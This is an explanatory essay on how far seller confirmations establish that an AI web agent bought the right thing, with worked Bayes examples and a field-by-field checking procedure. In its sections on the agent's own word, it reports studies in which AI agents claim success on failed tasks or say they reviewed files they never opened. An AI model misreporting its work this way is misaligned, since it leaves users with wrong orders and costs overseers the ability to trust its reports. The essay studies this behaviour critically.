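# What Transaction Confirmations from Web Agents Do and Do Not Establish

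## What a confirmation is and who writes it

A web agent is an AI system that uses websites on a person's behalf by opening pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. Several large companies now let such agents spend money. In 2025 Amazon began testing Buy for Me, a feature of its shopping app in which an agent buys goods from other brands' websites. In June 2026 Visa connected its payment system to ChatGPT, and Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, reported that the chatbot could then buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. Three months later Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, opened its checkout to agents that work inside a browser. Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, reported that these agents can edit a shopper's checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms it.

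After the agent finishes, the person usually receives a confirmation that the transaction went through, such as a success page, an order number, a receipt or an email. People take this as evidence that the agent did its job, but how good the evidence is depends largely on what information the writer of the confirmation had. The writer is nearly always the seller's software, which has a good deal of information about the order but none about the conversation that led to it.

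### How an agent's purchase runs

Suppose Ana Marques wants one refundable return ticket from Lisbon to Oslo, out on 9 March 2027 and back on 16 March, for under 400 euros. She also wants two 250 ml bottles of unscented lotion sent to her father's address. She types each errand to a web agent and goes back to work. Each request is everything she typed for that errand, including the limits.

To buy the lotion, the agent searches, chooses a shop and opens a product page. Many products come in several versions, or variants, so the agent has to pick a size and a scent, often from menus where the shop has already selected an option. It adds the product to the cart and sets the quantity to two. It then fills in a form with the recipient's name, the delivery address, a contact email, a delivery method and a card. If Ana has an account with the shop, the form may already contain her own address.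 Booking the flight works the same way, but with different fields (a field is any one checkable detail of an order). The agent chooses flights, then a price tier (the class of offer, such as a refundable or non-refundable fare), and then enters the passenger's name.

The agent can back out until it presses the button that places the order, which makes the browser send a final message to the seller's server. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms, identified this message for every task. It is an HTTP request, the format browsers use to send data to servers, with a particular address, method and set of required values. The test's software intercepted the request and blocked it before it reached the seller. Some web transactions have no single decisive message because they involve a chain of irreversible steps, and *ClawBench*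 left these out. Most ordinary purchases do have one, and the values the agent sends in it are the submitted order.

The seller's server checks those values, requests payment from the card company and records the order as an entry in its own database, with the product, variant, quantity, name, address and price. The warehouse uses this entry to pack the order, and an airline uses its equivalent to check passengers in. The seller's software usually creates the confirmation only after the entry is written, by filling a template with values from it.

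Amazon's Buy for Me adds another company to this chain. A customer taps the Buy for Me button on a product page in Amazon's app, then confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. The agent then enters the customer's name, address and payment details on the brand's website. The brand sends the confirmation email and handles delivery and returns. So the customer approves the order on Amazon's page, but the brand bases its confirmation on what the agent entered.

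### Four things that look like one

When people shop for themselves, the request, the submitted order, the recorded order and the message about it rarely differ. The person who wants unscented lotion also looks at the scent menu and later opens the email. Delegating the purchase separates these four things, and an error can occur at each step from one to the next.

The agent turns the request into a submitted order. It may misread the instruction, overlook a menu, or encounter an inaccurate product page. The seller's system then processes the submitted order and records the result, and it can reject a card or drop an item that has sold out. The confirmation message is filled in from the recorded order using a template, which may leave fields out.

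A message can also become outdated, because it shows the record as it stood when the software composed the text. Shopify's *Notifications variables reference*, which lists the values a shop can print in its emails, illustrates what can change later. An order can acquire a cancellation date and a reason (inventory, customer, declined, fraud or other), and the current quantity of an item can be lower than the original. One variable holds the product and variant names from the time of sale, while others hold the current names, so two templates could describe the same purchase differently if the merchant had since renamed the product.

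Each of Ana's errands could go wrong in one detail. For the flight, the agent might book the cheapest fare on the right planes, which is non-refundable, while getting the name, route, dates and price limit right. For the lotion, the product page might open with the lavender version selected and the agent might not change it, so the shop records two 250 ml bottles of lavender lotion, addressed to Ana's father. Both are wrong orders, meaning that the agent placed them but each differs from the request in at least one required field. The seller's systems still work correctly. The card payment clears, the order number is real, and whatever details the email gives about the purchase are accurate. Ana finds out about the fare when she tries to cancel the trip, and about the lotion when her father opens the parcel.

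### What the seller can know

The shop could not tell that the lavender order was a mistake, because plenty of customers want lavender and the shop never saw Ana's instruction to the agent. It saw just the submitted order, so its confirmation could only repeat what the agent sent and add the shop's own details, such as a price or a delivery date.

Sellers' terms already divided the work this way before agents existed. The *Acknowledgement of order* passage in Cartier's terms of sale leaves the buyer to review the emailed message and "confirm that it accurately reflects your intended order". Under both Cartier's terms and those of Amazon's international store, such a message is not yet an acceptance of the order. Leaving this check to the buyer makes sense when the buyer filled in the order form. When an agent filled it in, the buyer may never have seen the page where the choice arose.

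Something similar happened with Buy for Me. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that around Christmas 2025 Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, noticed a flurry of orders from addresses that read like gibberish followed by "buyforme.amazon". She was not worried at first ("We were getting customers"), but then people started complaining. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that another stationery seller, Angie Chua, received orders through the same channel for products that her brand no longer sold or had out of stock. The trade blog EcomCrew's *Amazon’s “Buy for Me” Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers* also cites reports that some customers bought one item through Amazon while the brand received an order for a different or cheaper one.

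These are sellers' recollections, and they don't show how often the problem occurred. It also seems to have begun in listings that Amazon's software generated automatically, before any agent reached a checkout. The recollections still fit the pattern, because a brand that receives an order for the cheaper notebook will correctly confirm that order without any way of knowing which notebook the customer tapped.

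Visa has run into the same gap in payment disputes. Jack Forestell, its chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet that the company settles disputes by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. With agents, both answers can be yes even though "something happened in the middle that caused a problem", as with Ana's lavender lotion.

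There are partial exceptions. Shopify's order record has room for a free-text note, which can come from the customer, and an agent could paste Ana's whole instruction into it. The shop would then have her request, or the agent's version of it, but an ordinary email template would just print the note next to the items. A company that runs both the assistant and the shop, as Amazon does with Alexa, could in principle compare the request with the order. But web agents do most of their work on other people's websites, where the seller has only the order.

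### The kinds of confirmation

Confirmations differ in who produces them and in how much of the recorded order they show. The table gives the usual pattern, but some sellers depart from it.

| Confirmation | Who produces it | When | What it normally prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success page | The seller's website | Seconds after the final submission | An order number, often the items and the total |
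| Order number or booking reference | The seller's order system | When it creates the record | Nothing about the contents |
| Card receipt or bank alert | The payment company or the card issuer | When the charge goes through | Merchant, amount, date, last digits of the card |
| Itemised receipt | The seller | With the payment or the dispatch | Items, quantities, prices, tax |
| Confirmation email | The seller's mail software | Usually within minutes | Whatever the seller's template includes |
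| E-ticket receipt | The airline or a travel agency | When it issues the ticket | Passenger, flights, dates, class, fare code, baggage, price |

Success pages range from a line of thanks to a full list of the items ordered. Ampwall, a small music marketplace, redesigned its success page in November 2026. *Order success page update* (Charles, 2026) describes a list of line items grouped by the artist or label that sold them, with each seller's contact email. The page appears in the browser that placed the order, so when that browser belongs to an agent, the person may never see the page and learn of it only through the agent's report.

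An order number identifies an order record but doesn't describe its contents. Shopify gives each order a number that is unique within the shop, such as 1004, and a random confirmation number, such as XPAV284CT, which a shop may show the customer instead. Shopify does not guarantee that the confirmation number is unique. Ana can use either number mainly to find the recorded order. A card receipt gives about as little detail. If the lavender and unscented bottles cost the same, her bank would send an identical alert for both.

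For ordinary goods, the confirmation email can give the most detail of these. A Shopify template can print the product title and variant, the quantity, the price of each line, the shipping address and any subscription terms. For the wrong lotion order, the line might read "Body lotion - 250 ml / Lavender", and Ana could quickly catch the error if she read it. The template can also show the payment status, which may still be "pending" or only "authorized", so an order alone does not establish that the seller has the money. Merchants can edit these templates, however, so Shopify's list of template variables shows only what an email could contain.

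Amazon, by contrast, limits the product information in its confirmation emails. Its help page for business customers, *Order confirmation and order messaging*, describes an email that gives the recipient's name, the shipping address, the cost and the planned delivery date but names only one item, however many the order contains. The full list is on the order history page. Around July 2026, shoppers noticed that the company's emails had stopped naming products. Gruber (2026) quotes a report in The Verge whose writer ordered retainer cleaning tablets and received the line "Your Beauty item is confirmed!" The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon’s new order confirmation emails seen boosting phishing risk* (2026) describes a customer who bought a portable photo printer and was told that "luggage" was on its way.

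Amazon says the change protects privacy by reducing the customer information it shares outside its app and website. Gruber thinks Amazon really wants to keep purchase data from competitors, above all Google, which can use Gmail users' mail to learn what they buy. Whichever is right, Amazon chose what to put in the email for reasons unrelated to whether a buyer can check an order. If Amazon filed Ana's lotion under Beauty, the email would use the same words for the lavender bottles and the unscented ones, so she would have to open the order page to tell them apart.

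Air travel separates the record from the message more clearly than retail does. An electronic ticket is a database entry, as the Polish airline LOT explains in *Electronic flight ticket*, and the email a passenger receives only reports it. Under the rules of IATA, the airlines' trade association, the ticket counts as issued when a serial number is attached to the reservation record, and a travel agent who issues one must also give the passenger a receipt. Air Tahiti's *Information to provide to customers* calls this document an itinerary receipt and requires it to carry a set of legal notices. The notices make the receipt long, but it may still not answer Ana's question.

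One such document, *Recibo de Bilhete Eletrónico / Electronic Ticket Receipt* (2024) from TAP, the Portuguese national airline, covers a return trip from Lisbon to Brussels. It lists the passenger's name, a booking reference, a ticket number, flight numbers, dates and times, the baggage allowance, and a booking status of "OK". It gives the class as "PLUS", with a fare code for each leg (BF0PLU00 for the outbound flight). The receipt does not state whether the passenger can get a refund, and it refers to the carrier's fare rules for conditions of use. If Ana's receipt followed this format, she could easily check her name and both dates, but to check the word "refundable" she would have to know what the fare code means or look it up.

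The price is also easy to misread. A Brazilian office issued the Brussels ticket, so the total is in reais, and the only amount in euros is the base fare of 508. At the exchange rate on the receipt, the total with taxes and surcharges is roughly 700 euros. Someone who checked the base fare against a limit in euros would be off by almost 200.

TAP publishes the missing information elsewhere. TAP's *Booking information* refers customers to the ticket's terms and conditions, available through the confirmation email, and to a separate page for refund conditions by fare and route. According to TAP's *Book*, the earlier page for choosing flights has a section headed "Conditions" and a breakdown of the price by passenger, fare, taxes and surcharges. Only Ana's agent passes through that page. Ana has a reason to check the conditions soon, because TAP refunds any fare, including the non-refundable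 ones, within 24 hours of purchase.

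## The case for treating a confirmation as proof that the task is done

Suppose the shop's email about the lotion reaches Ana at work. She sees the subject line, "Order confirmed", and doesn't open the message. Her simplest option is to take it as proof that the agent has finished the errand, and forget about it. Some companies build much the same rule into their agents. *Reliability tips*, a guide for customers of the web agent company Skyvern, recommends ending an agent's instructions with a line such as "COMPLETE when you see 'Order confirmed'".

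There is a decent case for relying on a confirmation to check a purchase, and most of that case is sound, though nobody seems to have made it in print.

### Why the seller's message is good evidence

The seller normally sends a confirmation because something has happened in its own system. The payment company Stripe describes a typical sequence in *Fulfill orders*, a guide for shops that use its checkout page. Once the buyer completes the checkout, Stripe notifies the shop's server, waits up to ten seconds for a response, and then sends the buyer's browser to the shop's success page. A shop also has reason to avoid confirming orders that don't exist, since each one would leave a customer waiting for a parcel that isn't coming.

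So the message rules out many failures. The agent didn't get lost on the website or fill in the form and stop before submitting it, the lotion hadn't sold out, and the card company didn't decline the card. Ana also doesn't have to do anything to get this evidence, because the shop sends it anyway.

Better evidence is usually harder to get. *Output format*, part of the documentation for the open-source web agent Browser Use, advises developers to check a completed purchase "against the destination system", meaning the seller's own records. A business whose systems are connected to the seller's can do that automatically. Ana can't query a shop's database, and unless she logs in to look at the order page, the email is the best evidence she will get.

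The confirmation also carries weight because it comes from someone other than the agent. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence about agents' purchases by what it could support in a dispute. The agent's own record of what it saw ranks lowest, because it establishes only what the agent reports having seen. A digitally signed confirmation ranks higher, since the merchant cannot later deny having committed to its terms. The payment processor's record ranks higher still, and can establish the amount, the merchant, the time and the payment status. An ordinary thank-you page is not digitally signed, so it falls short of the middle grade, but it is still stronger evidence than the agent's word.

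### What the agent's own word is worth

If Ana ignores the email, she has to rely on the agent's report, and agents often say a task is done when the system's records show it isn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. Advani examined 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change flights, process returns and fix phone problems. A program grades each run by comparing the system's final state with the correct one, so the grade doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

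The agents failed 1,730 of these runs. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent claimed success in its last message, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database. This happened in roughly one in ten of all the airline and retail runs. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. All eight model families in the sample date from around the turn of 2026, so current agents may do better or worse.

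In the telecom tasks the figure was only 3%. Advani suggests that false claims may have been rarer there because the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, but warns that one domain with 15 false successes isn't enough to establish the cause. If the suggestion is right, it supports relying on the confirmation, which also gives the customer a source of information other than the agent.

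Advani then repeated the exercise on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps where agents enter "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Agents entered "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field. The share was lowest in the simulated Amazon app, at 65.2%. Advani suggests this is because placing an order is a concrete step whose absence is hard to hide. The sample leaves out two agent designs that always enter "success". It also uses models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were about two years old by then, so the 75.8% is a poor guide to agents on sale now.

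Ana could instead have a second model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Researchers call such a checker, whether a model or an ordinary program, a verifier. Advani tested five models as verifiers, each with five kinds of prompt, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a verifier rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. Giving the models the full specification of the task, which even the agent had not seen, made little difference.

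The verifiers seem to have treated confident language as a sign of success. The best verifier score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the agent's closing message from the record. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of labelled runs, reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The five verifiers were models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one might do better. Still, these results suggest that Ana would learn more about whether her lotion was on its way by reading the email she had not opened than by asking another model of that generation.

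These figures give limited support to the argument for confirmations, because a tau2-bench run fails whenever the final state differs from the correct one. Advani's failures therefore include changes that the agent made wrongly as well as changes that it never made. A customer could detect a missing refund because no message would arrive from the seller. But if the agent exchanged a shirt for the wrong size, the shop would confirm the exchange as usual. Advani does not report how many failures were of each kind, so we can't tell from the study how many of the false claims could have been exposed by checking for a confirmation.

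Newer models have the same weakness in a different kind of work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review every file in a collection and report how they had done so. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both since succeeded by newer models. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report was misleading, either because it claimed a full review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

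Smyth and colleagues made the collections large because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and reading files is very different from buying lotion. An agent could skip a file without leaving an obvious gap in its report, and no one else sends a record of which files it read. One advantage of relying on a purchase confirmation is that it comes from the seller.

### What the arrival of a confirmation changes

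Ana can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the message should change her mind. For each outcome, she multiplies how common it is by how often a confirmation follows it, then compares the results.

As a made-up example, suppose that 100 attempts at a purchase produce the right order 60 times, a wrong order 15 times and no order 25 times. Suppose also that Ana receives a confirmation after 98% of placed orders, right or wrong, and after 1% of attempts that place no order. The 2% of orders without a confirmation allow for accidents such as one that Stripe describes, where a buyer pays and then loses the internet connection before the success page loads. The 1% allows for software faults, misread pages and occasional forged success messages.

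| Outcome | Attempts (invented) | Chance of a confirmation (invented) | Attempts with a confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 60 | 98% | 58.8 |
| Wrong order | 15 | 98% | 14.7 |
| Missing order | 25 | 1% | 0.25 |
| Total | 100 | | 73.75 |

A confirmation follows 73.75 of the attempts, and an order exists in 73.5 of those:

P(order exists | confirmation) = 73.5 / 73.75 ≈ 99.7%

Before the email arrived, the figure was 75%. On whether the shop has an order from her, then, Ana can stop worrying. The chance that the order is the right one also goes up, from 60% to nearly 80%:

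P(right order | confirmation) = 58.8 / 73.75 ≈ 79.7%

But all of that gain comes from excluding the missing orders. The ratio of right orders to wrong ones is 4 to 1 both before the email (60 to 15) and after it (58.8 to 14.7). The wrong-order rate, the share of confirmed transactions that are wrong orders, is about 20%.

Ana can see why by using odds. She updates the odds between two outcomes by multiplying them by the ratio of how often a confirmation follows each. For placed against missing orders, that ratio is 0.98 / 0.01, or 98, so the odds rise from 3 to 1 to 294 to 1. For right against wrong orders, it is 0.98 / 0.98, or 1, so the odds stay the same. A more reliable mail system would hardly help. Even if every placed order led to a confirmation and no missing order did, the chance that a confirmed order was right would be 60 in 75, or 80%.

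An unread confirmation therefore separates placed orders from missing ones, and does not separate right orders from wrong ones.

This conclusion depends on giving right and wrong orders the same 98% chance of a confirmation. That seems fair, because the shop never saw Ana's request and nothing would make its software handle a lavender order differently. Some mistakes, such as a postcode that doesn't exist, stop the process, but then the shop records no order and the attempt counts as missing. The main exception is a mistake in the contact email, which sends the confirmation to somebody else. If two of the 15 wrong orders had this mistake, the chance of a right order after a confirmation would rise from 79.7% to about 82%.

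In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a laboratory example of a system that responds identically to right and wrong requests. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, let agents complete a task on one version, and then changed one detail of the interface without notice. In one run, the agent entered a meeting's participants in a field the calendar no longer recognised. The calendar ignored the field, saved the meeting without participants, and returned the same "accepted" reply it gave to correct requests. Across the tests with complete documentation, agents whose experience was out of date told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

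The researchers designed the replies to be identical, so the experiment doesn't show how often real services behave like this. They also cite a separate test in which four of five live services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error. A shop that ignored a gift message or delivery instruction in the same way could confirm the order without it.

The same arithmetic shows how much the confirmation adds to the agent's own report. Suppose the agent reports success in 98% of the cases where an order was placed and 45% of the cases where none was, the second figure being borrowed loosely from Advani's airline figure. Its report would raise the chance that an order exists from 75% to about 87%, while the confirmation would raise it to 99.7%. Neither would change the 4 to 1 odds that an order is right rather than wrong.

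If no email comes, Ana can't conclude that no order exists. In the example, 26.25 attempts end without a confirmation, and an order exists in 1.5 of them, or nearly 6%. Stripe tells shops not to rely on the success page alone to trigger delivery, because a paying customer may never reach it. An agent told to continue until it sees "Order confirmed" might buy the lotion again if that page never loads. Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, similarly asks whether the money moved exactly once when an agent reports a successful refund. Ana can infer at least one order from a confirmation, but she can't rule out a second.

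How well it works in practice to treat a confirmation as proof depends mostly on how common wrong orders are, which has to be measured. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 84 placed the right order, one placed a wrong order and 15 placed none. A confirmed order would then have a 98.8% chance of being right, and for a cheap purchase most people would accept that without checking further. Wrong orders may well be this rare in tasks with few fields to fill in, such as renewing an existing parking permit.

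On the other hand, the rule becomes less useful as agents get better at reaching the end of a checkout. If 80 of 100 orders were right, 20 were wrong and none were missing, the chance that Ana's order was right would be 80% both before and after the confirmation email arrived.

All of this assumes that she doesn't open the message, whose text is separate evidence. A line reading "Lavender" would often appear after the wrong order and hardly ever after the right one, so reading it could greatly raise the odds that the order was wrong.

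### Who accepts a completion signal

Skyvern's rule is mainly a way to make the agent stop. The company explains that without a clear end point, an agent may keep clicking or give up too early. In the same guide, Skyvern warns that agents "can silently produce wrong results" and may leave a default value in a form where the customer's own value should go. This is almost exactly what happened with Ana's lavender lotion. The company recommends checking for such errors before the agent submits the form.

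Skyvern's own practice has followed the same division. In an account of its first autonomous order, Skyvern lists extracting the confirmation number as the last step, after the agent had checked the variant, the price and the contents of the cart. The number showed that the order had gone through, but the evidence that it was the right order came from the earlier checks.

Other developers are more cautious about completion signals. Browser Use's documentation for version 1.0 of its agent describes the success flag as the agent's own verdict and recommends verifying important actions independently. A glossary entry from another vendor, Notte's *What is a verifier in browser agents*, calls checking only the final web address "a common shortcut" that misses failures. Notte gives no figures for how common the shortcut is, but it is tempting because many shops send every buyer to the same kind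 of address after payment.

*WebRetriever* (2026), a test suite for comparing agents, comes fairly close to accepting a final page as proof that the task is done. The instructions for its model judge list a final screenshot as evidence of the end state, including whether it shows the "correct summary or confirmation". The judge also receives the network requests and the sequence of addresses the agent visited, and must break each task into separate requirements. WebArena, an older and widely used suite that runs on copies of websites, also relies partly on addresses. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), it combines them with text matching and with programs that inspect the agent's answer and the state of the page.

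Several recent suites avoid completion messages altogether:

- *StressWeb* (2026) runs scripts at set points during a task, for example to check that the agent has filled in the required fields correctly, and disregards the agent's own claims of success.
- *WebPageBench* (2026) compares the events that the interface records during the run, along with their values, against the conditions of the task.
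- Zhang and colleagues reject rules based on the address or the final page. Since *ClawBench* blocks the final submission, there is no genuine confirmation to look at, and a model judge compares the values the agent tried to submit with those a person submitted for the same task.

In one suite, though, a success message does prove that the task is done. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 small tasks, such as filtering a table of invoices to show late payments in euros. Each page contains hidden code with the target values. When the agent applies its choices, the code compares them with the target and shows a success banner only if they match. An agent that filters the wrong table or picks dollars gets no banner. A shop could give Ana equally strong confirmation only if it had her request to compare with the order.

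## The case for comparing every field with the request

Ana, unlike the shop, has the instruction she gave the agent, so she can check the details in the confirmation email against it. On this view, a confirmation is useful only for the details it contains.

In its terms, Cartier asks buyers to make this check, and several test suites grade agents in a similar way. Hardly anyone has argued that people who delegate their shopping should do this as a rule, perhaps because it seems obvious. But the check works much better for some fields than for others.

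### How each field goes wrong

The table covers six fields that matter in most shopping and travel orders. Its entries on what confirmations print describe common practice, though some sellers differ.

| Field | How an agent gets it wrong | Why the site accepts it | What the confirmation usually prints | Would reading reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | Leaves the preselected option, or picks a near match | Every option on the menu is for sale | Product title and variant, sometimes only a product code | Yes, if the variant is in words. A code needs looking up. A feature missing from the text stays hidden. |
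| Date | Swaps day and month, or keeps a date that has since changed | Any future date with availability is valid | Date and local time | Usually. A date like 09/03, or an appointment time, may need the seller's date format or time zone. |
| Passenger name | Enters the account holder, or a short form of the name | The airline doesn't know who means to travel | Name, often in capitals with the surname first | Yes, if it is the wrong person. A mismatch with the passport needs the passport. |
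| Recipient | Keeps a saved address, or invents a missing detail | The form mainly checks the format | Name and address in many emails, a phone number less often | Yes, if the detail is there and the reader knows the right one. Otherwise no. |
| Quantity | Adds an item twice, confuses packs with units, or repeats the whole order | Customers buy in all sorts of numbers | Quantity on each line | Yes, within one order. Pack contents may need looking up. One email can't reveal a second order. |
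| Price tier | Takes the cheapest fare, or leaves a subscription ticked | Each tier is a genuine offer | Total price, and a fare code or plan name | Often only with a look at the fare rules. If the message has no code or plan name, no. |

*InsightEmb* (2026), a study of how agents can reuse advice from earlier tasks, gives a simple example of the variant error. The request was for a women's sweater in light heather grey, size large, for under 50 dollars. One agent opened the right product and clicked "buy now" without choosing a colour or size. A second agent, which had been advised to check every attribute before clicking, found the same sweater and selected both options before buying it.

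*SkillRL* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their failures, lists buying before setting the options as a common error. It also lists a less obvious one, failing to notice that the price changes after a size or colour is selected. An agent could therefore choose the right variant but exceed the price limit, which any confirmation that prints the total would reveal.

Exchanges are harder to check. According to *SkillMAS* (2026), wrong item codes and near-miss replacements dominated the difficult failures in its return and exchange tasks. A customer might ask for the same shirt one size larger and get the larger size in another colour. If the shop's message identifies the replacement only by its code, the customer has to look up the code in the catalogue to see that the colour is wrong.

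Some requirements never appear on a menu. *Shopping Companion* (2026) classified 69 failed GPT-5 shopping runs by type of error. In 27, the agent claimed a product had a feature, such as "ultrasonic" or "pet-safe", without confirming it on the product page, typically because it had inferred the feature from the product's title. These agents were recommending products, but the problem would carry over to a purchase. The confirmation email would probably repeat the title, so the buyer would have no more evidence of the feature than the agent had.

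Dates go wrong partly because websites require them in different formats. On one version of the railway site in *WebPageBench*, an agent has to convert "4 October 2026" into the numeric format that the date box accepts. An agent that made a similar mistake with Ana's date, 9 March, could book 3 September, and the airline would have no reason to object. She would see the error at once if the receipt spelled out the month.

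Time zone errors are harder to notice. Suppose Ana asked for a video appointment with an Oslo clinic at 15:00 her time, and the agent chose 15:00 from the clinic's calendar. The email would show "15:00", which seems to match her request, but the appointment would start at 14:00 in Lisbon.

The request can also change while the agent is working. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) involves booking a conference trip. In one version, the task first gives a start date that is a day late, and the correction arrives with the agent's first search or booking result. An agent that keeps the old dates fails, even though its confirmations would match the original instruction, so the comparison has to use the latest version of the request.

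Recorded cases of agents entering the wrong passenger are hard to find, but booking forms make the error easy. If Ana asks an agent to book a ticket for her father, her airline account might fill in her own name, and the airline would still sell the ticket. A store account can similarly fill in her saved address on an order meant for him. These errors are among the easiest to catch by reading the confirmation, because Ana knows her father's name and address. She is less likely to know whether his passport includes a second surname that is missing from the booking.

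A repeated order is different because each confirmation can be correct on its own. *AGIBenchmark* includes a booking that gets an ambiguous reply because the site has passed the request to the operator but has no confirmed result yet. In one version, the ticket already exists, so an agent that books again without checking ends up with two. Each would have the right name, date and quantity. Ana would discover the duplicate only if she noticed the second email or a second charge on her card.

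An agent can choose the wrong price tier and still satisfy every other limit. One of the deliberately wrong solutions in *AGIBenchmark* books a cheap first-class fare, which meets the time limit and the budget but breaks another of the task's rules. Agents also tend to accept options that the site has preselected. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added manipulative design elements to 55 real consumer websites and observed how five agents and 29 people dealt with them. One element was a preselected membership costing $99.99 a year.

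Individual agents avoided preselected options 13% to 37% of the time, and the people did so 44% of the time. The differences between people and agents were not statistically significant for this kind of design. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may be more careful. An itemised confirmation would list a preselected membership as an extra line, but a bank alert would show only a slightly larger total.

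### The checking procedure

Ana can turn the comparison into a routine:

1. Before the agent buys anything, list every required field and the values that would be acceptable.
2. When the confirmation arrives, copy out the value it prints for each field.
3. Put both values in the same form, for example by converting units and writing dates the same way.
4. Mark each field as a match, a mismatch or not shown.
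5. Treat every field that is not shown as unresolved until the order page or the seller's conditions settle it.

The list has to come first because people easily talk themselves into accepting whatever has already been bought. It also shouldn't come from the agent's account of what it did, because an agent that misread the request would repeat the mistake in the list, and the list would then match the confirmation.

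Normalising the values takes some judgement. *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026) describes a manual review of 441 product details that an automatic comparison marked as wrong. Many were right and differed only in form, such as "1200" for "1200 thread count" or "wall sticker" for "wall stickers". The reviewers also accepted "water-resistant" for "waterproof", which someone buying boots for a wet climate might well reject. Converting units and standardising spelling is safe enough, but when Ana writes the list, she should decide which synonyms to accept, for example whether "fragrance-free" will do for "unscented".

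Suppose the lotion email follows the fuller kind of template. The check then looks like this:

| Field | Acceptable value | Printed value | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Body lotion | Body lotion | Match |
| Size | 250 ml | 250 ml | Match |
| Scent | Unscented or fragrance-free | Lavender | Mismatch |
| Quantity | 2 bottles | 2 | Match |
| Recipient | Her father, at his address | Her father, at his address | Match |
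| Type of purchase | Single purchase | Nothing | Not shown |

One mismatch makes this a wrong order. *WebPageBench* applies the same all-or-nothing rule. In one of its railway tasks, a ticket with the wrong tariff meets six of the seven conditions and scores zero. The shop in *InsightEmb* gives partial credit, so the sweater bought without a colour or size scored 0.6 out of 1. Partial credit may be useful for training an agent, but it is a poor guide to whether Ana should send the lotion back.

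For the flight, suppose the receipt follows TAP's format and the total comes to 372 euros:

| Field | Acceptable value | Printed value | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Ana Marques, as in her passport | MARQUES / ANA | Match |
| Route | Lisbon to Oslo and back | Lisbon to Oslo and back | Match |
| Outbound date | 9 March 2027 | 9 March 2027 | Match |
| Return date | 16 March 2027 | 16 March 2027 | Match |
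| Number of tickets | 1 | 1 | Match |
| Total with taxes | Under 400 euros | 372 euros | Match |
| Refundable | Yes | A fare code, with no conditions | Not shown |

The last row of this table is still open, so Ana has to resolve it under the procedure, whereas a hurried reader would probably see no mismatches and file the receipt. She looks up the fare conditions, finds that the ticket is non-refundable, and changes the mark to a mismatch. If the airline is TAP and she does this within 24 hours of the purchase, she can still get her money back.

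Bayes' rule shows why an omitted field can't count as a match. In the made-up example used earlier, there were 60 right orders for every 15 wrong ones after a confirmation arrived. Suppose that 9 of the 15 wrong orders have an error in a field the email prints in plain words, and that the other 6 have errors only in fields it omits. If Ana reads the email carefully and every printed field matches, she can rule out the 9:

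P(right order | all printed fields match) = 60 / (60 + 6) ≈ 91%

That is a real improvement on 80%, but the remaining 9% comes entirely from the fields she hasn't seen, so rereading the email won't reduce it. If an Amazon email names only a category, almost all of the product errors would be in the fields it omits.

### Field comparison in ClawBench

Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this procedure on real websites in April 2026. To build their 153 tasks, they asked people to list sites they regularly use and propose errands on them. A person then completed each task in the same recording setup the agents would use. This produced a reference order and identified the final request that the software would have to intercept.

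Eight models then attempted every task through the same browser software. Each had the details of an invented customer called Alex Green, a working email account, a fake credit card and 30 minutes. The sites were live, so the agents had to deal with real menus, logins and defences against bots. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each run against the human reference. A run passed if the values in the final request were correct or equivalent in meaning, or if the agent had done everything right up to an allowed stopping point, such as a phone verification step.

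The best agent, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1%, GLM-5 24.2% and GPT-5.4 6.5%. On 68 of the 153 tasks, every model failed. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but what the runs show about checking orders is less dated.

The software intercepted a final request in 111 of the 1,224 runs, or 9.1%. The published scores imply about 215 passes, so at least 104 runs passed with no captured request to compare. For those runs, the judge had to rely on the rest of the recording.

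The project page of Zhang and colleagues shows how this works for an Uber Eats order of one Pad Thai, delivered to the customer's home address, with the note "no peanuts". The URL pattern for the final request is a placeholder that can never match. The judge instead checks that the agent reached the last step of the checkout, that the cart holds exactly one Pad Thai, that the delivery address is right and that the note is there. This is still a field comparison, but it uses the screen recording in place of the submitted order.

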